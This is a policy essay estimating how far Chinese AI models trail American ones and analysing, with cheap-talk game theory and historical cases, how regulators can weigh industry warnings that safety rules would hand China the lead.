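Since 2023, Chinese models have reached each level of ability about seven months after American ones on average, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Its estimate, which combines many tests into a single score, has ranged from four to 14 months. Those figures end in December 2025, but American government tests gave similar results in 2026. CAISI (2026), the government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model released in June matched an American model released about six months earlier in overall ability, and one released about four months earlier in hacking.

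DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. But developers choose which results to publish. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, so that developers could not train their models on those questions. On a public science exam, V4 Pro scored 90% and the best American model 96%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 much worse at hacking than the latest leading models.

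Popularity rankings show the smallest gap. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the American lead on Arena fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. But if both models answer an ordinary question correctly, voters can only choose on style, so the ranking reveals little about how well models do hard tasks.

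All these measures compare released models. The newsletter ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead, because American developers often hold back their best models for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The gap may also have grown recently. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in late November the best American model scored 65 on a widely used index and the best Chinese one 47, and it mentions an estimate that the gap is nine months. That index had just changed its tests, which explains a little of the difference. Overall, the 2026 evidence suggests that released Chinese models are six to eight months behind.

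### Chips, electricity and talent

The American lead comes mostly from chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment puts the ratio at about ten, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the United States 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, a ratio of five, but this counts all such chips in each country, not just the leading developers' chips.

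IFP estimates from past progress that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. A developer that gives up a small share of its computing power therefore loses very little time.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese industry uses nearly two-thirds of it and that electricity cannot replace missing chips. Cheap power does help Chinese developers run less efficient chips.

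Talent is more evenly spread. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and a growing number stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025, Qian reports. Leading Chinese developers also pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that the Trump administration could squander this advantage by driving Chinese researchers out, which AI safety rules would not do.

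The government can also lengthen the lead by tightening chip limits. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's AI computing power comes from such rentals. For each 10% of these rentals that the rule stops, China's most advanced computing capacity would fall a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028, so stopping half would set it back more than five months. But the rule exempts systems that recommend videos or products, and Chinese companies might rent through intermediaries.

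China's own chips cannot yet fill the gap. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making an advanced type of memory that AI chips need, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo said 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can handle long training runs.

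### What existing laws cost

California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls duties of this kind "relatively cheap asks". Its author, Scott Alexander, favours AI safety rules, so he has a reason to call them cheap. Anthropic, which supported the California law, said the law mostly formalised what leading developers already did. Anthropic already had the staff and documents, so complying cost it less than it would cost a newcomer.

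Neither of them put a reliable price on compliance, but an example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a developer employs 50 people at $500,000 each to comply. That is $25 million a year, or 5% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 0.05% for one that earns $50 billion. If safety tests also took 1% of the developer's computing power, the loss would set it back about a day and a half, on IFP's estimate of what computing power is worth. **Paperwork on this scale could hurt a small developer, but it could not hand the lead to China.**

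Estimates of the cost of the European Union's AI Act are more definite. In 2021 the European Commission, which was defending its own proposal, expected compliance to cost €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for checking it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels institute that had worked on the Commission's supporting study and so had its own work to defend, replied that the costs would fall only on high-risk systems, and mostly on companies that did not already take the required precautions.

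None of these figures covers the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude, because lawmakers added those duties after the Commission made its estimate. The European figures are therefore a poor guide to what frontier developers pay.

### What China requires of its own developers

China is stricter than California in one respect, although the race claim usually assumes that Chinese developers are free of such rules. Since August 2023, a company has generally had to pass a security assessment and register its chatbot with the government before offering it to the Chinese public. Under the official testing standard, the company draws on at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is supposed to refuse. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

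China's approval rules for AI models mostly target politically forbidden content, discrimination and misuse of personal data. They don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research, so a Chinese developer can train a very capable model and use it internally without approval. American proposals focus more on weapons, hacking and loss of control.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, and it did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building hacking tools. Anyone can download the model and remove the safeguards it does have.

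Chinese officials have begun to address the same dangers as American officials. Thorbecke reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the Chinese government warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI in a September 2026 policy document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. She argues that China already has "burdensome regulations" and is no excuse for American inaction. Chinese companies do face rules, as she says, but those rules do little to limit how fast they can build more capable models. She also quotes Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they can feel the risks that worry Americans.

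It is unclear how Beijing would treat a Chinese model that could hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos can. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers whether the government would license it, lock it down or let the developer release it.

### Delaying a release

*Fast-following* means staying close behind a leader at lower cost by learning from what it releases. ChinaTalk compares it to cycling behind another rider to avoid the wind. Chinese developers train on answers from American models, adopt methods Americans have already shown to work, and can buy specialised training data months later at a much lower price.

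ChinaTalk estimates that America's advantage in computing power should put it about 13 months ahead of China, but that distillation lets China make up about 6.5 of those months. The remaining gap of about 6.5 months is close to the gap measured in the tests. ChinaTalk thinks other kinds of fast-following narrow the gap slightly further, and concludes that **China is about 6 to 7 months behind but would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not fast-follow**.

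If the government made American developers hold each new model for six months while outsiders tested it, research would continue, so the best model in America would be as good as it would have been without the rule. But the newest American model that Chinese developers could learn from would be six months older. If Chinese progress depended entirely on American releases, China would fall from 6.5 months behind to 12.5. If it didn't depend on them at all, China would stay 6.5 months behind the best American model in existence, but its models would be almost level with the American ones on sale. The true result would probably fall somewhere between the two.

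The cost of safety rules would be mainly commercial. American developers would earn less from each model and might buy fewer chips as a result. ChinaTalk expects them to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The American government has already delayed a release. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the company took the model offline three days after its release. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI also scaled back the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, and critics said such restrictions held America back just as China was closing the gap. Five months later, another Anthropic model led the index that Tom's Hardware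 cites, well ahead of any Chinese model. This is only weak evidence that delays are harmless, because these delays were short and much else changed in the meantime.

Some evidence suggests that fast-following matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites an unnamed source who said that Z.ai's next flagship model was late partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. The new rule on rented computing power took effect only in mid-November, so it can't explain much of the delay before then. But Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

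ChinaTalk's conclusion depends on several uncertain assumptions. IFP based its estimate for distillation on scarce evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. IFP also supports tighter chip limits, which are easier to justify if computing power matters a lot. The gap also could not double overnight, because Chinese developers would keep what they had already learned. Even if they made no further progress, the gap would grow by only one month each month, so it would take at least six months to reach 13 months.

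Better security could also make a release delay less useful. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data harvested through distillation by 90–99%. If so, Chinese developers already learn less from each American release, and a delay would keep less from them, so policymakers can't simply add the benefits of the two measures together.

The most serious objection is that Chinese developers could learn to lead by following. The analysis that quotes Sheehan compares America to a speedboat pulling a water-skier, who has to slow down when the boat does. But Chinese developers, unlike a water-skier, can move forward on their own, because they have their own chips and researchers. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that the founder of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reason he gave was that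 copying could narrow the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leader. His reasoning supports ChinaTalk's view that fast-following alone will not put China ahead, but the ban also shows that a large Chinese company is trying to do more than follow.

### Slowing development

A limit on computing power reduces what American developers can build. The table applies IFP's figures to different limits, on the assumption that fast-following always gains China 6.5 months.

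| Computing power given up | American advantage left | Lead from computing power alone | Lead after fast-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| A quarter | 12 times | 11.7 months | 5.2 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | None |

This supports ChinaTalk's judgement that a moderate limit of this kind would take away a chunk of the US lead but probably not all of it. The United States would keep more of its lead if slower American progress left Chinese developers with less to copy. But the number of months of lead that extra computing power provides is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten estimates one to two years for a tenfold advantage, while IFP's figures imply about 11 months.

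A delay that recurs with every model is more dangerous to the American lead than a single one. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed in November would apply to each new model. Suppose each generation of models takes six months, and that in the worst case all work on the next one stops during the wait. A 90-day wait stretches each generation to nine months, so after two years the developer has made only 16 months of progress and is eight months behind where it would have been. With a 60-day wait, it is six months behind. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, either wait could use up most or all of the lead.

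In practice the loss would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with older models while they waited, and chip limits might slow China as well. In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei accepts that if democracies unilaterally slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

### Whether a short lead is worth protecting

The race claim also requires the loss of the lead to be large, lasting and worse than the harm the rules prevent. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that it is none of these. Abiri calls giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three false promises.

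One argument against safety rules is that the United States can gain a durable lead in AI without them. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last, citing a performance gap between American and foreign models that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But a small percentage gap can hide large differences on hard tasks, and by Epoch AI's measure, American models have led by about seven months on average since 2023. Each American model loses its advantage quickly, but American developers have kept the lead by releasing better ones.

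Supporters of the Regulation Sacrifice also say it would speed up innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". The evidence from past industries supports a milder claim, that moderate rules usually do little harm. Much of the research he cites on this point is about pollution, and it can't show that a cap on computing power would be harmless, because such a cap is meant to slow development.

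His best argument is that deregulation would make countries less secure. In the near term, he expects it to leave them exposed to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Later, more capable models could help small groups make biological weapons, and developers racing each other might deploy systems that nobody can control. Fast-following strengthens this argument. If a Chinese developer can match a dangerous American model within about six months and release its version publicly, America gets a six-month advantage and then faces the same danger from anyone who downloads it.

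**The best reply is that even a short lead could be decisive if AI speeds up AI research.** Suppose America is six months ahead when it builds a model that makes research five times as fast. When China builds a similar model six months later, American developers will have made 30 months' worth of progress at the old rate. If hacking ability grew at the same pace, Noahpinion argues, the leader might be able to attack its rival's banks without fearing an equal response. This is a reason to worry about losing even a few months at the wrong time.

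The example assumes that research would become five times as fast. If experiments still needed enormous amounts of computing power, the gain would be smaller, and America's larger supply of chips would matter more. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also rejects the idea that the winner takes everything, because competing models are becoming interchangeable and the most popular one keeps changing. But popularity among customers today is weak evidence about what would happen once AI could do most of the research.

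Delays from separate rules can also add up. A two-week safety test uses up little of a six-month lead, but twelve such tests for different agencies, one after another, would use up nearly all of it. Governments could avoid most of this delay by running the tests at the same time and accepting each other's results. Abiri's evidence covers individual rules, not their combined delay.

A rival is also not certain to slow down if the United States does. Officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned in January 2026 that Chinese developers lacked the resources to rival the American leaders, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). Those developers might see an American slowdown as their best chance to catch up, and spend more as a result. China's shortage of chips would limit their progress but not stop it.

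The possibility of faster research strengthens both sides' arguments. The closer AI comes to improving itself, the more a month's delay could hurt America, and the more dangerous it becomes to skip a safety test. The government would therefore need to decide how much of its lead it is willing to give up for safety. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, people can cite the race with China to oppose any limit on development, however large the lead becomes.

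## How far to discount the claims made about AI

When an official proposes a safety rule for AI, a developer may reply that the rule would give China the lead. The developer knows its own costs and plans better than the official does, but it would have a reason to make this claim even if the rule were harmless. The official needs a way to decide how much weight to give the claim.

### What an interested speaker can tell a listener

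*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty for the speaker if they prove false. In its model, a speaker who knows something a listener doesn't sends her a message, and she then makes a decision that affects them both. If the two want different decisions, he gives her only a range instead of telling her exactly what he knows. His messages can be more informative when their interests are closer.

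Suppose the harm from a rule could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the official wants to match the rule to the true harm. The firm wants her to treat the harm as 10 points worse than it is. If she believed the firm's exact figures, it would report a harm of 30 as 40. Once she learned to subtract 10, the firm would add 20, and she would soon be unable to infer the true harm from an exact figure.

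The firm can still inform her with two vague messages. "Small" means a harm below 30, so she assumes 15, and "large" means a harm above 30, so she assumes 65. A firm facing a harm of exactly 30 wants her to assume 40, which is 25 away from both, so neither message serves it better. The firm does better with "small" when the harm is below 30 and with "large" when it is above 30. If it wanted her to overestimate the harm by 25 points or more, she would learn nothing from either message. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the original proof but found that the theorem was right.

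According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can tell a listener everything if they want exactly the same thing, but nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed. The notes also mention speakers who want the same decision whatever the truth is. A firm that wants no rule, whether the harm is 5 or 95, is one of these speakers, so it will send whichever message most discourages the rule.

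### A worked example

Most firms are a little more constrained than that, because they deal with the same officials for years and some of their staff would object to an outright lie. Their warnings therefore carry some information, and the *likelihood ratio* measures how much. It is the chance that someone would make a statement if it were true, divided by the chance they would make it if it were false.

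The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose other evidence suggests that a rule has a 20% chance of doing serious competitive harm. Firms would warn of such harm 95% of the time if the rule threatened it and 80% of the time if it did not. Out of 1,000 such rules, 200 would do serious harm, and firms would warn about 190 of them. They would also warn about 640 of the other 800. Of the 830 warnings, 190 would be right, so a warning raises the chance of serious harm from 20% to about 23%.

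Now suppose firms back a warning with something they would lose if it were false, and that they do this for 60% of harmful rules but only 10% of harmless ones. There would then be 120 true warnings and 80 false ones.

| What the official hears | Chance if the rule is harmful | Chance if it is harmless | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warning | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
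| Costly warning | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| No warning at all | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 6% |

An ordinary warning barely changes the official's estimate, while silence lowers it a lot, because firms so rarely miss a chance to complain.

If firms warned about every rule, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and a warning would leave the chance of harm at 20%. A warning would be evidence that a rule was harmless only if firms warned more often about harmless rules than about harmful ones, and there is no reason to think they do. **Discounting a claim means going back to the other evidence, not believing the opposite.** Coleman, who compared what oil companies told regulators with what they told investors, points out that "crying wolf" is dangerous because some threats are real.

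The other evidence therefore matters more than the warning. If the official initially thinks there is a 2% chance that a paperwork rule would do serious harm, an ordinary warning raises her estimate to 2.4%. If she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a strict limit on computing power would do so, the same warning raises her estimate to 54%.

Ten firms that gave the ordinary warning independently would together raise the chance from 20% to about 58%. But firms in the same trade association share interests and often share a draft, so ten letters from them may provide little more evidence than one.

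### Applying the discount to both sides

American technology companies have used the warning about China against privacy laws, then antitrust bills, then AI rules. The warning is weaker evidence against any one rule when the same speaker uses it against many kinds. An official who hears it again should ask how large the American lead is and whether the proposed rule would slow the technology's development or only its sale.

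Developers' calls for AI rules should be discounted too, since a lab might support a law that would burden its smaller rivals whether or not AI was dangerous. But the lab's self-interest isn't evidence that AI is safe, just as an oil company's self-interest isn't evidence that a fuel rule would be cheap. Evidence about the danger has to come from tests and incidents that outsiders can examine.

Readers can check some of these claims without trusting the people who make them. WIRED reports that Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, defended the company's call for tougher state laws by saying, "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold." The threshold is $500 million in annual revenue, so anyone can check his claim by listing the companies that exceed it.

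A developer can also support regulation in general while opposing particular rules. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a hostile post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken California's SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and European rules while presenting itself as a supporter of regulation. The post also says the company opposed independent agencies and enforcement before any harm had occurred. If so, Anthropic's general support for regulation committed it to little. The company later called for an agency that could block dangerous models, which would constrain it more if a government created one.

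### Statements against interest

People tend to believe a company that says something against its own interest. This trust is justified only if the company would really lose by being believed and would be less willing to accept that loss if the statement were false.

Dario Amodei's call on 12 September 2026 for developers to slow down seems to go against Anthropic's commercial interest, but it cost the company no immediate sales. AI shares fell sharply afterwards, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Anthropic still released its next model, Opus 5.5, ten days later. The company's explanation was coherent. It wanted to slow models that could fully automate AI research, not the ones it was already selling.

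A warning about danger can also advertise a system, because one that could threaten civilisation must be very capable. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked by warnings from Anthropic's researchers, but that some of this might be publicity as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares. OpenAI's decision to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, which Dagens PS also reports, is better evidence of real concern, since the company gave up a product it had planned to launch in October. That concern was about the model, however, so the decision is not evidence about China.

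A company's statement that harms one of its interests may serve another. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". He was applying the competitiveness argument to a rule the company had written for itself. Dropping the promise damaged Anthropic's reputation for caution, which might make his explanation seem candid, but it also freed the company from a commitment that could have become very expensive. Anthropic would have wanted that freedom whether or not a pause would really have put it behind.

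### Does the older record apply to AI?

Past disputes are better evidence about how people argue than about what will happen to AI. Companies that sell chatbots have much the same reason to exaggerate as companies that sold chlorofluorocarbons, so the low likelihood ratio applies to AI claims too. But the 20% starting figure can't be reused, because the ease of trucking old batteries to Mexico is no guide to how fast a Chinese developer can catch up.

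AI may confer military power, which would make losing to a rival more harmful. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $50 billion of harm but has a 23% chance of causing a competitive loss. If that loss would be $100 billion in sales, the expected loss is $23 billion, and the rule is worth having. If it would be a military disadvantage that the country values at $1 trillion, the expected loss is $230 billion, which exceeds the rule's benefit. An official can therefore doubt that a rule would cause a competitive loss and still have to take the claim seriously. But the harm from unsafe AI could be just as large. A rule that reduced the chance of a $30 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point would prevent $300 billion of expected harm.

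Leads in AI may also compound if AI speeds up AI research. The United States eased its satellite controls after fifteen years and still led in space, but a country that fell behind in AI might be unable to catch up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares, thezvi says the company told investors it would lose to rivals unless it achieved this kind of self-improvement in its AI. Shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the claim deserves more weight than a similar one in a speech. But Anthropic's closest rivals are American, and a rule for all American developers would slow them too. The prospectus supports the idea that leads compound, but not that China would benefit.

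Governments also make the race claim. Their warnings are not necessarily independent of industry's, even though they have intelligence reports and no AI model to sell. In the earlier dispute over REACH, three national leaders repeated German industry's warning within days of its presentation in Brussels. An official who repeats what developers have told her adds no information, and politicians have their own reasons to favour growth. A government does add information when it publishes measurements, as the American testing centre CAISI did for Chinese models.

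The race claim is also weaker for AI than for past industries because Chinese developers learn from American models, whereas Mexican smelters did not need new American smelters to copy. A rule that delays American releases therefore slows Chinese developers a little too, though a rule that slows American research may slow them much less.

The harm from AI could also reach every country, as ozone loss did, whereas lead dust near Monterrey stayed in Mexico. A country that stayed ahead by skipping safety tests could suffer from its own failures, which makes winning less valuable. A national rule also gives less protection, because a dangerous model built elsewhere could still do harm at home. That is a reason to seek a treaty like the one on CFCs, and to expect only modest results from national rules in the meantime.

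### Companies that advertise the danger

Tobacco companies are a poor guide to what AI companies say about danger. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to call for more research instead of attacking the evidence directly. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts them with AI executives, who say their own products might one day wipe out civilisation. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of a catastrophe.

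Kayser-Bril, who works for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the warnings distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and made developers look like the only people who could control it. Elon Musk and other executives asked for a pause on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and then praised America's voluntary rules. According to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months later.

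The timing fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it would be the same if the executives were sincere and the politicians believed them. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed and long before the AI Act, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The theory also implies that developers would talk about distant dangers while resisting binding rules against them. Altman's testimony in 2025 fits that, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's requests for limits in 2026 fit it badly. Most of those requests came after Kayser-Bril's article appeared in April.

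He may still be right that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. An official can guard against this by asking what each rule would do about those harms, whatever the executives believe.

The difference from tobacco also affects where to look for bad faith. Lawyers searched cigarette companies' files for evidence that the companies knew of a danger they publicly denied. AI developers already publish a good deal about the dangers of AI, so their files would be more useful for information about competition. If a company tells Congress that a three-month delay would hand the lead to China, its own planning documents should include an estimate of that delay's effect.

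### Tests a regulator could apply

To discourage false claims, a regulator could start by asking how the loss would happen and how large it would be. "China will win" is almost impossible to check, but anyone could see if a more specific claim turned out to be wrong, such as "A six-month delay would cost us a fifth of next year's revenue, because our customers would switch to these two Chinese models."

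Anthropic has disclosed that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This supports the claim that delaying releases is expensive, but it does not show that the lost revenue would go to China. If the delay also applied to Anthropic's American rivals, customers would have fewer newer models to switch to.

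Regulators can compare a company's warning with what it tells investors. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2003) models a speaker with two ways to send a message, only one of which penalizes false statements. A company is in a similar position, with its securities filings as the penalized channel and its speeches as the other. Coleman suggests that regulators offer to give particular consideration to comments that include the matching excerpts from those filings. If a company sends none, the regulator can reply that the company's own disclosures do not support its warning.

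Anthropic would pass a simple version of this test. Its prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says AI could "destabilize the geopolitical order", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Yeni Şafak reports that the prospectus also says the company's precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't take them. This is close to the competitiveness argument, but the statement doesn't estimate the loss, and it concerns the company's own measures, not a law.

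A risk warning in a share filing is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies selling shares list so many risks. Listing a risk doesn't mean that the company expects it to happen, as Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* explains. Filings therefore often sound gloomier than speeches. Elon Musk called AI data centres in space "a no-brainer" in January 2026, but his company SpaceX told investors that they "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*.

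The test works best in the other direction, when a company predicts disaster to a regulator but barely mentions it in a filing. The company has every reason to list risks in the filing, so the regulator has good grounds to doubt the prediction.

When a firm could prove its claim with data, its silence is revealing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which claims can't be verified, with models that Grossman and Milgrom developed in 1981, in which a speaker can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose ten firms face losses of $1 million to $10 million from a rule, and each can prove its own figure. The firm that would lose $10 million publishes its accounts so that the regulator won't take it for an average case. The $9 million firm now has the largest loss among the silent firms, so it publishes too, and this continues until only the firm with the smallest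 loss has nothing to gain by publishing.

Real companies also withhold figures to protect trade secrets, so a regulator should let them show the figures in confidence or to an independent auditor. If a company still refuses, the regulator can reasonably assume the figures would not help its case.

One test of a company's competitiveness argument is whether it would support the rule if its rivals had to obey it too. Anthropic said in a June 2026 report on self-improving AI that it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. That is easy to say before anybody offers the deal. DuPont also said that it objected to acting alone, but it fought the EPA's 1980 proposal, which made deeper cuts depend on foreign action. A regulator could write a similar condition into an AI rule, with stricter limits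 that begin only when named rivals accept them. A company that then raises new objections probably had another reason all along. Agreement is weaker evidence than refusal, since the company may simply expect China never to sign.

Thezvi read Anthropic's October prospectus as saying that the company would not slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its main training run by at least six weeks. The company was therefore willing to give up a little more than investors might have expected, though six weeks is far short of a pause.

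Finally, the regulator can set a date to review the rule and ask each company to put its forecast on record before the rule starts. A company that expects to give more warnings would then risk its credibility by exaggerating this one. The forecast should name the measure to be used, such as the gap between American and Chinese models on the government's own unpublished tests, because otherwise each side will later pick the measure that suits it. A reporting rule could wait two years for its first review, but a limit on development would need one every few months, since a lead of six to eight months could be gone before a two-year review began.
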